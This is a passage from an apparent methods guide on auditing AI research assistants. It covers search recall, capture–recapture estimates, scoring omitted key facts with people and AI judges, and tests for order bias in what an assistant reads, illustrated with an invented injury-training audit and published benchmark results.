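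Cormack and Grossman's *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* distinguishes the quality of a method's results from its reliability, meaning how consistently it gets an acceptable result. A rule with an average recall of 80% may be better than one with 85% if the second sometimes stops at 40%. The manufacturer is making one decision from one report, so it should care more about the bad cases than the average.

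### Comparing the sources with a known list

If experts have already listed the relevant studies, an auditor can count how many of them the assistant found. This takes far less reading than checking a random sample. The count is reliable only if the list is complete, it addresses the same question, and nobody used it to design the search.

The main search in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, found 145 of the 146 eligible studies that the reviewers already knew about. They acknowledge that this wasn't an independent measure of recall, because they had chosen their search terms with the help of known studies that they had previously missed. They also rechecked 50 randomly chosen records that they had initially passed over and found none eligible. By the rule of three, up to 6% of such records could still have been eligible.

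Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, used lists that were harder to contaminate. They took questions from 20 Cochrane reviews published after the chatbots' training data ended, and put them to three chatbots with web search in July 2026. They worded each question as a patient, a clinician and a researcher would, and asked each version four times. They compared the 720 answers with the 442 studies that the reviews had included.

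The average answer cited 39.2% of the studies in the matching review. The chatbots differed widely:

| Chatbot | Studies cited per answer | Average recall of one answer | Recall of all 240 answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT | 15.8 | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 37.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 17.3% | 26.9% |

Some of the difference comes from the length of the answers. The reviews included an average of 22 studies each, so a chatbot that cites four will miss most of them even if every citation is right. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary chat, not deep research modes, which search for longer and might do better. They also counted only the studies that the answers cited, so their figures don't show whether a chatbot read a study and left it out.

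The chatbots tended to miss smaller studies. Studies cited in at least one answer had a median of 195 participants, compared with 97 for studies cited in none. After allowing for publication year, citation count and free access, each doubling in size raised a study's odds of being cited by 50%. Search engines may rank large trials higher, or chatbots may treat size as a sign of quality; the researchers couldn't tell which. If the manufacturer's assistant also tends to cite larger studies, it is more likely to have missed an evaluation of one small site than a study of a whole industry.

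Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, tested seven deep research products. They gave the products the topics of 72 published surveys of research on language models and counted how many of the surveys' 3,815 cited papers each found. In November and December 2025, OpenAI's product, based on o3, had the highest recall, at 20.9%, and ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest, at 3.2%.

The headline figure for o3 was slightly better than its average over three runs, which was 17.8%. The prompts for DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao excluded papers that weren't on one preprint site, and Gemini's prompt mistakenly described every topic as part of AI alignment. These faults didn't affect o3, but they make the ranking of the products unreliable. They are unlikely to explain most of the missing papers.

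Zhang and colleagues later repeated the test on three newer models, using different prompts. These models found more of the papers in the matching surveys, mainly by listing more papers. Qwen3.8-Max had the highest recall, at 25.1%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 23.8% and Kimi-K3 at 20.9%. But Qwen3.8-Max listed an average of 171 papers per topic, and only 8% of them were in the survey. For comparison, o3 had listed about 35 papers, of which 29% were in the survey.

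### Whether the list is right

These results don't show that ordinary chatbots search better than deep research products. A Cochrane review aims to be complete, whereas a survey's author chooses papers to illustrate a broad field, and another expert could reasonably choose different ones. An assistant that finds 21% of one expert's choices may have found many others that are just as good. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that each topic has only one reference and that others might be valid.

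Even a Cochrane review's list of included studies may not include every relevant study. In Liu and colleagues' test, an average of about 27% of the studies cited in each answer were on neither the review's list of included studies nor its list of excluded ones. Some of these may have been irrelevant and others eligible but too new for the review, but nobody checked which.

In *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) compared the sources chosen by their automated system with those in a published review of whether AI-written messages persuade people better than human-written ones. The system included five of the review's seven studies, a recall of 71.4%. It also included three others. One had appeared after the review's cut-off date, one was a preprint from a website that the reviewers hadn't searched, and one was irrelevant.

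Taherinezhad and colleagues then raised the recall figure to 85.7%, or six out of seven, apparently by counting a study whose full text the system couldn't obtain. Counting it is reasonable when measuring the search, but not when measuring the finished analysis, which didn't use the study. They also counted the two valid extra studies as correct when they recalculated precision. If those two are relevant, they also belong on the list of relevant studies used to calculate recall. That list would then have nine studies, and the analysis included seven of them, or 78%.

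A list can also contain plain mistakes. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026) used the older model GPT-4o-mini to write searches for 81 published reviews. Average recall was 87%, but 62 searches found every listed study and 3 found none. When they examined five searches with low recall, they found that one of the "reviews" wasn't a systematic review.

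A known list therefore works better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the assistant left out a listed study that clearly meets the manufacturer's eligibility rules, it definitely made an error. But even if it found every study on the list, it may have missed others that the experts also missed.

### Pooling several searches

When no list of relevant documents exists, an auditor can build one by running several different searches, judging everything they return and treating the documents judged relevant as the full set. Search researchers call this *pooling*. It assumes that at least one search finds each relevant document. If every search misses a relevant document, the recall figure will be too high.

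Pooling works best when the searches differ. In *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, three further sources added 24 studies to those from the main search, although some may not have been in the database it covered. By contrast, the reviewers in *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to divide work among AI models, followed citations from 2,736 reports and collected details of 40,123 more papers, but then filtered these papers with the concepts from their original search. Ten passed the filter, and one was included in the review.

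That low yield shows that the original search missed few studies that used the expected terms. The reviewers admit that they can't rule out having missed studies that used other terms. A similar test would have falsely reassured the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, because filtering for the word "accident" would have removed every letter that called it an "unfortunate situation". The manufacturer's auditor should vary the method as well as the source, for example by listing every document from a site that ran the training, regardless of wording.

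A pool can miss many relevant studies. In Liu and colleagues' results, all 720 answers together cited 328 of the 442 included studies, or 74.2%. ChatGPT found 68.6% of the 442 across all its answers, but someone who treated the 328 as the full list would calculate that it had found 92%.

### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture is a method for estimating how many relevant documents all the searches missed. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If half the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

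With documents, two searches take the place of the two catches. If one search finds *a* relevant documents, the other finds *b* and both find *m* of the same ones, the estimated total is:

> *N* = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

The formula assumes that the collection doesn't change between searches, that the auditor correctly recognises when both searches have found the same document, and that the searches are independent. Independence means that a document found by one search is no more likely than any other relevant document to be found by the other.

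Liu and colleagues' data offer a rare chance to test the method, because the true length of the list is known. They didn't make this comparison themselves, so the estimates below are new calculations from their published counts. Claude found 236 of the included studies, ChatGPT found 303, and both found 212. The formula gives 236 × 303 ÷ 212, or about 337. The reviews actually included 442. The other pairs of chatbots do even worse:

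| Pair | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and ChatGPT | 236 and 303 | 212 | 337 | 442 |
| Gemini and ChatGPT | 119 and 303 | 115 | 314 | 442 |
| Gemini and Claude | 119 and 236 | 110 | 255 | 442 |

Both estimates that involve Gemini are lower than the 328 studies that the three chatbots found between them, so they can't be right.

The shortfall arises because Claude and ChatGPT tended to find the same studies, the ones that were easy to find. They had 212 studies in common, but would have had about 162 if they had searched independently. The larger overlap makes the number of studies still missing look smaller than it is.

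Suppose there are 50 large studies and 50 small ones, and each of two searches finds 90% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones. Each search finds 50 studies, and on average they have 41 in common. The formula then estimates a total of 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61 studies, when there are 100. The estimate is too low because both searches tend to miss the small studies, even if neither search influences the other.

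In this case, separate estimates for large and small studies would add up to the right total. An auditor can try the same correction with real documents, but has to know which features make a document easy to find. Size was one such feature in Liu and colleagues' study, and there were probably others, such as the review's topic.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If one assistant searches mainly published studies and another searches mainly maintenance records, they might find 30 and 20 relevant documents with only one in common. The formula would then give a total of 600, even if there were only 60. Two general-purpose assistants probably favor similar documents, so the auditor should treat their estimate as a minimum. If it shows many missing documents, the auditor has good reason to keep looking, but if it shows few, the auditor should still read a random sample of the unopened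 documents.

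## Finding facts the assistant read but left out

The assistant in the invented audit opened 52 relevant documents, but its report could omit the most important fact in them. Neither the elusion test nor the claim checks would detect that omission.

An auditor could read the report beside its sources and ask, "Is anything missing?" This is a poor question because it gives the auditor nothing specific to look for. It works better to replace the question with many small ones:

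1. Someone who hasn't read the report goes through the relevant documents and lists the *key facts*, the short facts that a good answer should contain, with the passage behind each one.
2. That person merges duplicates and grades each fact as *vital* (a good answer must contain it) or *okay* (useful but not essential).
3. The auditor then opens the report and marks each fact as present, partly present or absent.

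Someone who reads the report before listing the facts will probably list the ones it emphasises. The auditor has already checked 80 of the report's claims, so a colleague who hasn't read it should write the list.

### Key facts at TREC

Search researchers call key facts *nuggets*. The TREC search evaluations introduced nuggets in their 2003 question-answering track to grade answers to definition questions, which can have many correct answers. Assessors marked each nugget as "vital" or "okay", and answers lost marks for excessive length.

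TREC now uses nuggets to test systems that search a collection and write a cited answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe the latest results. The systems answered questions of two or three sentences in at most 400 words. One question, about the place of sport in society, had nine sub-questions, on topics such as athletes' pay, inclusion and equipment. Two measures summarise how complete an answer is:

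> Strict vital score = vital facts fully present ÷ all vital facts
>
> Sub-question coverage = sub-questions with at least one key fact fully present ÷ all sub-questions

A partly present fact counts for nothing in either measure. The best scores, on 22 questions, depended heavily on who did the judging:

| Who chose the relevant documents | Who wrote the key facts | Who looked for them in the answers | Best strict score | Best coverage |
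|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | AI, edited by people | People (20 entries only) | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| People | AI, edited by people | AI | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| People | AI | AI | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| AI | AI | AI | 0.43 | 0.70 |

The leading scores of 0.55 and 0.84 therefore come from facts that AI models wrote and GPT-4.1 looked for. The entry that achieved both was not among the 20 that people checked, so we don't know how the assessors would have scored it. But when both used the same list of facts, GPT-4.1 gave all 20 entries a higher strict score than the assessors did, with an average of 0.34 against 0.25. The two ranked the entries in much the same order, so AI matching may be good enough for comparing systems even if it inflates their scores.

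The last row shows how much the score depends on the list. When AI models also chose the relevant documents, the best strict score fell from 0.55 to 0.43, even though the answers hadn't changed.

These scores also don't distinguish key facts that a system read but left out from those in documents that it never found. To isolate the first kind, the auditor's colleague lists facts only from documents that the assistant opened.

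### Scoring the invented report

Suppose the colleague finds ten vital facts in the 52 documents and sorts them by sub-question:

| Sub-question (invented) | Vital facts | Present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do injuries fall after the training? | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Does the effect last? | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Which workers benefit? | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| What else changed at the sites? | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
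| Total | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The strict score is 6/10, or 6.5/10 with half credit for the partly present fact. Coverage is 4/4 because the report contains at least one fact for every sub-question.

Half credit can be too generous for a fact that is only partly present. Here, injuries at one site fell for six months and then returned to their old level, but the report mentions only the fall. The return to the old level is what matters to a manufacturer deciding whether to pay for the training.

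Suppose one of the three absent facts would reverse the report's conclusion. An appendix shows that the sites supplying most of the evidence stopped counting minor injuries when the training began. Under the old rule, their recorded injuries would have risen. Coverage is still perfect, and the strict score is still 0.60, the same as for a report that included this fact and left out one of the other six.

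One remedy is to give the decisive fact more weight. If it counts as five facts, the total weight is 14, so the invented report scores 6/14, or 0.43, and the report that includes the decisive fact scores 10/14, or 0.71. This separates the two reports, but the choice of five is arbitrary, and a weight of ten would give scores of 0.32 and 0.79.

A simpler method is for the auditor to mark the decisive facts before opening the report and fail any report that omits one, whatever its score. The auditor would then record a strict score of 0.60, or 0.65 with half credit, and note that one decisive fact is missing.

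### Why AI judges overlook omissions

Checking ten facts by hand is quick, but someone with hundreds of reports will want an AI judge. Language models have had particular trouble spotting omissions. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked what was missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to software code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score of 71%.

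Models found added text much more easily than deleted text. When the researchers inserted stray lines into poems and code, the three models they tested scored at least 86%, but the same models averaged about 39% at finding deletions in those kinds of text. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which looks up the relevant parts of a text, has nothing to look up where text is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the results considerably, which fits this explanation.

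These models are old by late-2026 standards, but their task was easier than an audit. They could compare the copy with the original, and the lines left in the copy matched the original exactly.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer AI judges. They studied the notes that AI "scribes" draft from conversations between doctors and patients. They built 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. The copy omitted a fact from the conversation in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202.

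The study tested eight versions of a judge based on GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off. The main measure was how often the judge rated the flawed note below its clean counterpart, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, a judge has no clean version of the same note for comparison, and the results were worse when it judged single notes. Two versions of the judge flagged about 41% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones. Fox and colleagues tried telling the judge to look for missing facts, asking it eight times, and having software rewrite its instructions. These changes mostly made the judge more or less likely to flag any note, without making it much better at telling notes with omissions from clean ones.

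### What listing the facts achieves

The two methods that did better both list the facts before checking the note. In one, a model extracts the facts from the conversation without seeing the note, another model removes weak entries and grades the rest, and the judge checks each remaining fact against the note. This method flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The other uses a single prompt, with reasoning turned on, to have the judge list the facts and then check them.

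| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note | What a flag contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight plain judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | $0.036 | A score |
| Separate list, graded and checked | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its grade |
| One prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score |

A flag from either method makes an omission much more likely, but the absence of a flag makes one only a little less likely. Suppose half the notes in a batch contain an omission. At these rates, a note flagged by the first method has about a 90% chance of containing one, and an unflagged note still has a 44% chance. For the single prompt, the figures are about 86% and 40%.

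The list accounts for only part of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave a plain judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its ability to tell the paired notes apart rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. On a smaller set of notes, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. This is another reason to report a decisive missing fact separately from the overall score.

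How much a list helps also depends on the model. A plain judge based on Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and 2% of the clean ones, although it too was much better at detecting added or altered content. Turning on GPT-5.4's reasoning raised a plain judge's score on paired omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A list may therefore help newer models less, but neither change closed the gap.

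Both methods almost always failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The first method caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. These cases lose less information, but a reader who looks only in the usual place will miss the fact. A research report has the same problem if it mentions the change in counting rules in an appendix but not beside the claim that injuries fell. The auditor should record whether and where each fact appears.

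Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools commercially, and they designed the first method themselves. They released the notes, prompts and judgements, so others can check the results.

### From clinical notes to research reports

Judges probably also overlook omissions in reports based on many documents, because they face the same difficulty there. The detection rates are less likely to hold, since they changed even when Fox and colleagues tried the two methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The separate list flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which earlier checks had found no fault. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of the same two groups. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier checks missed.

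Finding omitted facts should be harder for a research report than for a clinical note. Each note records one conversation, and the researchers listed about 38 facts for each. The 200 documents in the invented audit could contain thousands, most of which don't belong in the report. Several documents may also repeat, qualify or contradict the same fact. A model that extracts facts from each document separately could miss the importance of a new counting rule, because the rule matters only when combined with injury figures from another document.

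The auditor can test a judge on such reports by deleting known facts from copies of a few reports and counting how many of the missing facts the judge notices. The test should include some facts that a report states twice, with only one mention deleted.

### Learning what matters and checking one fact

Two papers from November 2026 approach the problem differently. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict which facts matter, while *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) starts with a fact someone has already chosen and tests whether a summary contains it.

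Lin and colleagues used 5,000 hospital admissions for which doctors had written summaries. They trained a model on most of these to predict which sentences in a patient's record a doctor's summary would reflect. For a new AI-written summary, the system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences from the record and uses a language model to check whether the summary covers each one. It flags any that the summary doesn't cover as possible omissions.

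Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a rival system that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.8, compared with 0.7 for the rival system. The difference is large, but the review had no control sentences to measure how often the clinicians would accept a false candidate. Each candidate also came with an AI-written explanation of its context, which may have swayed them.

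These figures measure precision, not recall. Lin and colleagues didn't have clinicians read the full records, which average about 580 sentences each, so nobody knows how many omissions the system missed. The model also learns from past summaries, so if doctors routinely leave something important out, it learns to leave it out too. A more basic problem for the manufacturer is that it is unlikely to have thousands of human-written safety reports to learn from.

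COVERAGE-TRACE needs no such archive. It changes one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how probable a language model finds the same summary before and after the change:

> Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

Here *S* is the summary, *X* is the original source and *X*′ is the altered one. ℓ is the average log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the summary, given that source. Δ should be large if the summary contains the fact, because changing the source should make the summary less probable, and close to zero if the summary omits it.

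Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without, using four small open models from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary without its fact than to a randomly chosen summary with its fact. Random guessing would score 0.5. Averaging over up to three replacements for each fact scored 0.76 to 0.83, while the best method that only compared texts scored 0.64.

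Much of the signal came from wording, since rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning also made the summary less probable. After the researchers subtracted that effect, the scores for a single replacement fell from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62. The method might therefore work poorly on research reports that paraphrase their sources. It also can't identify which facts deserve checking, so an auditor would still need the colleague's list.

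### How many omissions people catch

People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues didn't test people themselves, but they summarise three published studies:

- Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the other errors.
- Bedi and colleagues (2026) had clinicians review summaries with the source beside them. They found 50.4% of the omissions, which Fox and colleagues consider an optimistic figure.
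- Shen and colleagues (2026) tested twelve radiologists on reports with missing words. They caught between 42% and 92%, with an average of 61.8%, but a reader can often spot a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

The tasks are too different for a fair comparison with AI judges, and none involved a report based on hundreds of documents. The physicians who did worst had no source document to consult, which may explain part of their low score. In Biro's study, the physicians were about equally poor at finding omissions and other errors, which suggests that people don't share the AI judges' particular weakness with omissions.

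A second reader may not help much, because two people, like two searches, would probably miss many of the same things. The auditor should therefore give both readers the list of key facts as well as the sources.

### Who decides what is important

The list makes checking easier, but someone still has to decide what belongs on it, and experts often disagree. In Lin and colleagues' study, at least one of the two clinicians accepted 141 of the system's 250 candidates as meaningful omissions, but both accepted only 71.

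Written rules help AI models grade the importance of details more consistently. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the same details without guidance, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written guide, two models from different companies reached 0.66 on a larger set of details. But models can agree with each other and still differ from an expert. A physician on the research team regraded ten facts that had been flagged as "critical", without seeing the model's grades, and agreed on only one. After seeing the model's reasons, the physician agreed on six. The physician considered all ten medically relevant and disagreed only about how serious each omission was.

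In the invented audit, the person who graded the claims should also grade the key facts, with the manufacturer's decision in mind. For example, the cost of the course is vital if the manufacturer is choosing between two courses, but irrelevant if the law requires this one. A second person should grade the facts independently. If that person moved two of the ten vital facts to okay, the strict score for the same report could be from 4/8 (0.50) to 6/8 (0.75). If the two graders can't agree, the auditor can give the score under both sets of grades.

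Leaving a fact out is often good summarising. A report doesn't need to repeat a result from five copies of an evaluation, list every site's opening hours or give monthly injury counts when the annual total answers the question. The change in counting rules is only one line in an appendix, but omitting it is a fault because knowing about it could change the manufacturer's decision.

Treating every omission as a fault also makes a checker useless. When Fox and colleagues widened their rule to flag notes that left out any useful supporting fact, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the clean ones. A developer could satisfy such a checker by making the assistant include everything. A report that copied out all 52 relevant documents would get a perfect strict score but would save the manufacturer no reading. The audit protocol should therefore limit the report's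 length, as TREC does with its 400-word maximum.

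## Testing whether the evidence was selected and weighed fairly

A report can describe its sources accurately and still mislead, because the documents the assistant read may favour one side. Suppose that 39 of the 52 relevant documents opened in the invented audit support the claim that the training reduces injuries, and 13 oppose it. The report describes the evidence as mostly favourable, which is accurate for the documents the assistant read. But the assistant missed about 48 other relevant documents, as estimated from the random sample of unopened ones, and most of these may oppose the claim.

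If the assistant had opened documents at random, the 52 would probably resemble the 48, but searches don't work like that.

### How early findings steer a search

An assistant that starts with a favourable evaluation may borrow search terms from it, open similar results and stop once the answer looks clear. According to *Explore Before Committing* (2026), most deep research agents follow a single search path, so an early choice limits what they later retrieve and write about. Early exploration errors caused most failures on BrowseComp, a test that asks for hard-to-find facts. On two other tests, FRAMES and GAIA, more of the failures came later, when the agents used tools or combined evidence.

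Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how the first search result affected the answers of ten models. They made up the facts so that the models couldn't answer from memory. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the wrong document ahead of the right one raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine of the models. Too many responses were missing to judge the tenth, Claude Fable 5.

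When the models instead received the full text of all the evidence at once, order detectably affected only one of the ten. The difference may come partly from the limit of three tool calls per model, which allowed one search and two documents. A real assistant can usually read much more.

The models also went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it saw the wrong document first but also opened the right one. When it didn't open the right one, it chose the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in most trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. An auditor who sees in the log that an assistant opened opposing evidence therefore can't assume that the assistant took it into account.

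The user's wording can also affect what a search finds. In another test, Xiao and Yu added a wrong guess to the question and asked the model to check it. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 43.5 points, mostly because its searches found less opposing evidence, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The auditor should read the manufacturer's original request, because "We think the training works, can you confirm?" may have produced different documents than a neutral question would have.

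### Comparing the documents read with all the relevant ones

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, treat the problem as one of sampling. They score each document from −1 (fully opposes the claim) to 1 (fully supports it), then compare the average score of the documents the assistant read with the average for the *candidate pool*, meaning every document available for the question.

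In the invented audit, the pool is the 100 or so relevant documents. If each supporting document scores 1 and each opposing document scores −1, the average of the documents read is:

> (39 − 13) ÷ 52 = 0.50

The auditor doesn't know the pool average, because nobody has scored the missed documents. Xiao and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Before the search, a model predicts every document's score from information available in advance. The average prediction is the starting estimate.
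2. When the assistant opens a document, the method takes the actual score minus the predicted one.
3. It divides this error by the number of documents in the pool, by the probability that the assistant would choose that document, and by the probability that the search would last until that round. Documents that the assistant was unlikely to read therefore count for more.
4. It adds up the results, divides by the maximum number of rounds and adds the answer to the starting estimate.

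In symbols:

> Estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) × Σ (*Y<sub>t</sub>* − *m<sub>t</sub>*) ÷ (*N* × *p<sub>t</sub>* × *s<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *m̄* is the average prediction, *K* is the maximum number of rounds and *N* is the number of documents in the pool. For the document opened in round *t*, *Y<sub>t</sub>* is the actual score, *m<sub>t</sub>* is the predicted score, *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability of choosing it and *s<sub>t</sub>* is the probability of reaching that round. The sum covers the rounds that took place.

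A small invented example shows why this works. A pool has two supporting documents, each scored 1, and two opposing documents, each scored −1, so its true average is 0. The search opens one document, with a 40% chance of choosing each supporting document and a 10% chance of choosing each opposing one. Over many runs, the average score of the documents read is 0.6. If the model predicts 0 for every document, the corrected estimate is 1 ÷ (4 × 0.4) = 0.625 when the search opens a supporting document and −1 ÷ (4 × 0.1) = −2.5 when it opens an opposing one. The search opens a supporting document 80% of the time and an opposing one 20% of the time, so the corrected estimates average 0.

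The method is right on average, even with poor predictions, but only if the predictions are fixed before the search and the logged probabilities are the ones the search used. At every point the search could reach, each document must also have some chance of being selected, and each round must have some chance of taking place.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single run. In the tiny pool, no run gives an estimate near 0, and the estimate of −2.5 is outside the possible range of −1 to 1. Xiao and colleagues therefore move the estimate part of the way back towards the average prediction, which they call *shrinkage*, and clip it to that range. This makes the estimate steadier, but it is no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

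### How well the correction works

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions from MS2, a dataset built from medical systematic reviews, with two older models (Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B) running the searches. They also connected it to Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, and tested it with Qwen2.5-32B on 36 debate topics. *Error* is the average distance between the estimate and the true pool average. *Order sensitivity* is how much the estimate changes when the same documents appear with supporting ones first instead of opposing ones first.

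| Test | Measure | Average of documents read | Corrected estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS2 | Error | 0.174 | 0.158 | 9.2% |
| MS2 | Order sensitivity | 0.245 | 0.148 | 39.4% |
| Public agent | Error | 0.573 | 0.229 | 60.1% |
| Public agent | Order sensitivity | 0.585 | 0.075 | 87.2% |

The results for the public agent use only the first two documents from each search, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

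These figures overstate how much the probabilities contribute. For the public agent, the advance predictions alone had an error of 0.240, already 58% lower than the error from averaging the documents read. They had no order sensitivity because they ignore the search. On MS2, the correction without shrinkage did slightly worse than the plain average on both measures.

Shrinkage makes almost any estimate look more stable, so Xiao and colleagues also compared their method with simple shrinkage in 28 settings, matching the two on error. Their method was less sensitive to order in 10 settings and not detectably different in the other 18. When they matched the methods on order sensitivity instead, theirs had a larger error in 10 settings and a smaller one in 3. A rough score for every unread document would probably help an auditor more than a perfect log of probabilities.

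### When nobody logged the probabilities

Most auditors won't have that log. Without it, they can't tell how much extra weight to give a document that was unlikely to be selected, and the guarantee no longer holds. In a simulation, Xiao and colleagues estimated the probabilities from visible features of the ranking and did about as well as with the exact ones. A real assistant's choices also depend on what it has read so far, so they would be harder to model.

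Some documents may also have had no chance of selection. If an assistant always opens the top three results, no weighting can reveal what the fourth contained. The honest answer is then a range, found by supposing that all the unreachable documents support the claim and then that they all oppose it. For the 48 missed documents in the invented audit, this gives:

> Lowest: (39 − 13 − 48) ÷ 100 = −0.22
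>
> Highest: (39 − 13 + 48) ÷ 100 = 0.74

The evidence as a whole could therefore count against the training or strongly favour it. The estimate of 48 missed documents is also uncertain. If the true number is 139, the top of the earlier 95% range, the pool average could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.86.

The auditor could settle the question by reading every document. Suppose the auditor screens all 4,800 unopened documents and finds 48 relevant ones, of which 20 support the claim and 28 oppose it. The pool average is then (59 − 41) ÷ 100 = 0.18. This still favours the training, but much less than the average of 0.50 in the documents the assistant opened.

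A random sample takes less work, and the auditor knows each document's chance of selection, having set it. The sample of 1,200 unopened documents contained 12 relevant ones. If 5 of those support the claim and 7 oppose it, the estimated pool average is again 0.18. Assuming 48 missed documents, the 95% range is about −0.07 to 0.47. This is half as wide as the range without a sample, but it still doesn't rule out an even balance.

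### Why the correction can't measure the effect of the search

Suppose two assistants search the same pool. One sees supporting documents first and the average of what it reads is 0.50, while the other sees opposing documents first and its average is −0.10. The order made a difference of 0.60. If the auditor corrects both averages perfectly, both become 0.18, so anyone comparing only the corrected figures would conclude that order made no difference.

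Xiao and colleagues prove that if a method's expected result is the same pool average under every search policy, the expected difference between any two policies is zero. Such a method therefore can't measure how much the policies changed what the assistants read.

Measuring the effect of letting an agent choose documents or decide when to stop requires changing that policy and running the search again. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 runs, in which the documents were chosen either by the agent or at random, and the search ended either when the agent decided or at a fixed limit. The differences between corrected estimates were only weakly related to the measured effects of letting the agent choose (rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24 for the two models). Across repeats of the same question, the effects of letting the agent choose documents were moderately consistent, but the effects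 of letting it decide when to stop were not, so an auditor could learn little from a few reruns about whether an assistant stopped too soon.

### Reversing the order of the documents

The auditor can test for order effects without any probabilities:

1. Mark each relevant document as supporting, opposing or neither.
2. Run the assistant with supporting documents at the top of its search results, then with opposing documents at the top. Keep the question, model, collection and limits the same.
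3. Repeat each version several times, because runs vary even when nothing changes.
4. Have someone who doesn't know the order record the conclusion of each report.

If the conclusion changes with the order, it depends on something other than the evidence. Three runs of each version are too few to be sure of this. Even if all three supporting-first reports favour the training and none of the opposing-first reports does, a split that complete would occur by chance 10% of the time. With four runs of each, the chance falls to about 3%.

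Even when models can't choose what to read, the order of the documents can change some models' answers. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six small open models two conflicting documents on each of 920 yes-or-no health questions. Reversing the order changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct document first and 71.4% with it second. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models that reason before answering were generally less affected by order, so these figures may not apply to a current assistant. The order of an assistant's notes can also affect what it writes. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that AI summaries of several news articles were closest in meaning to the article the model saw first.

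Users of a commercial product usually can't rearrange its search results. They can instead ask the question twice, once hinting that the training works and once hinting that it doesn't, though this is a weaker test. Passing either test shows only that the conclusion is stable, because an assistant that always overlooks maintenance records will keep reaching the same wrong conclusion.

### Counting studies instead of documents

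The auditor now knows which way the documents lean, but several of them may report the same study. *Collecting data*, the Cochrane handbook chapter by Li, Higgins and Deeks, tells reviewers to link such reports because the unit of interest is the study. The auditor can usually find the duplicates by looking for matching sites, dates and numbers of workers.

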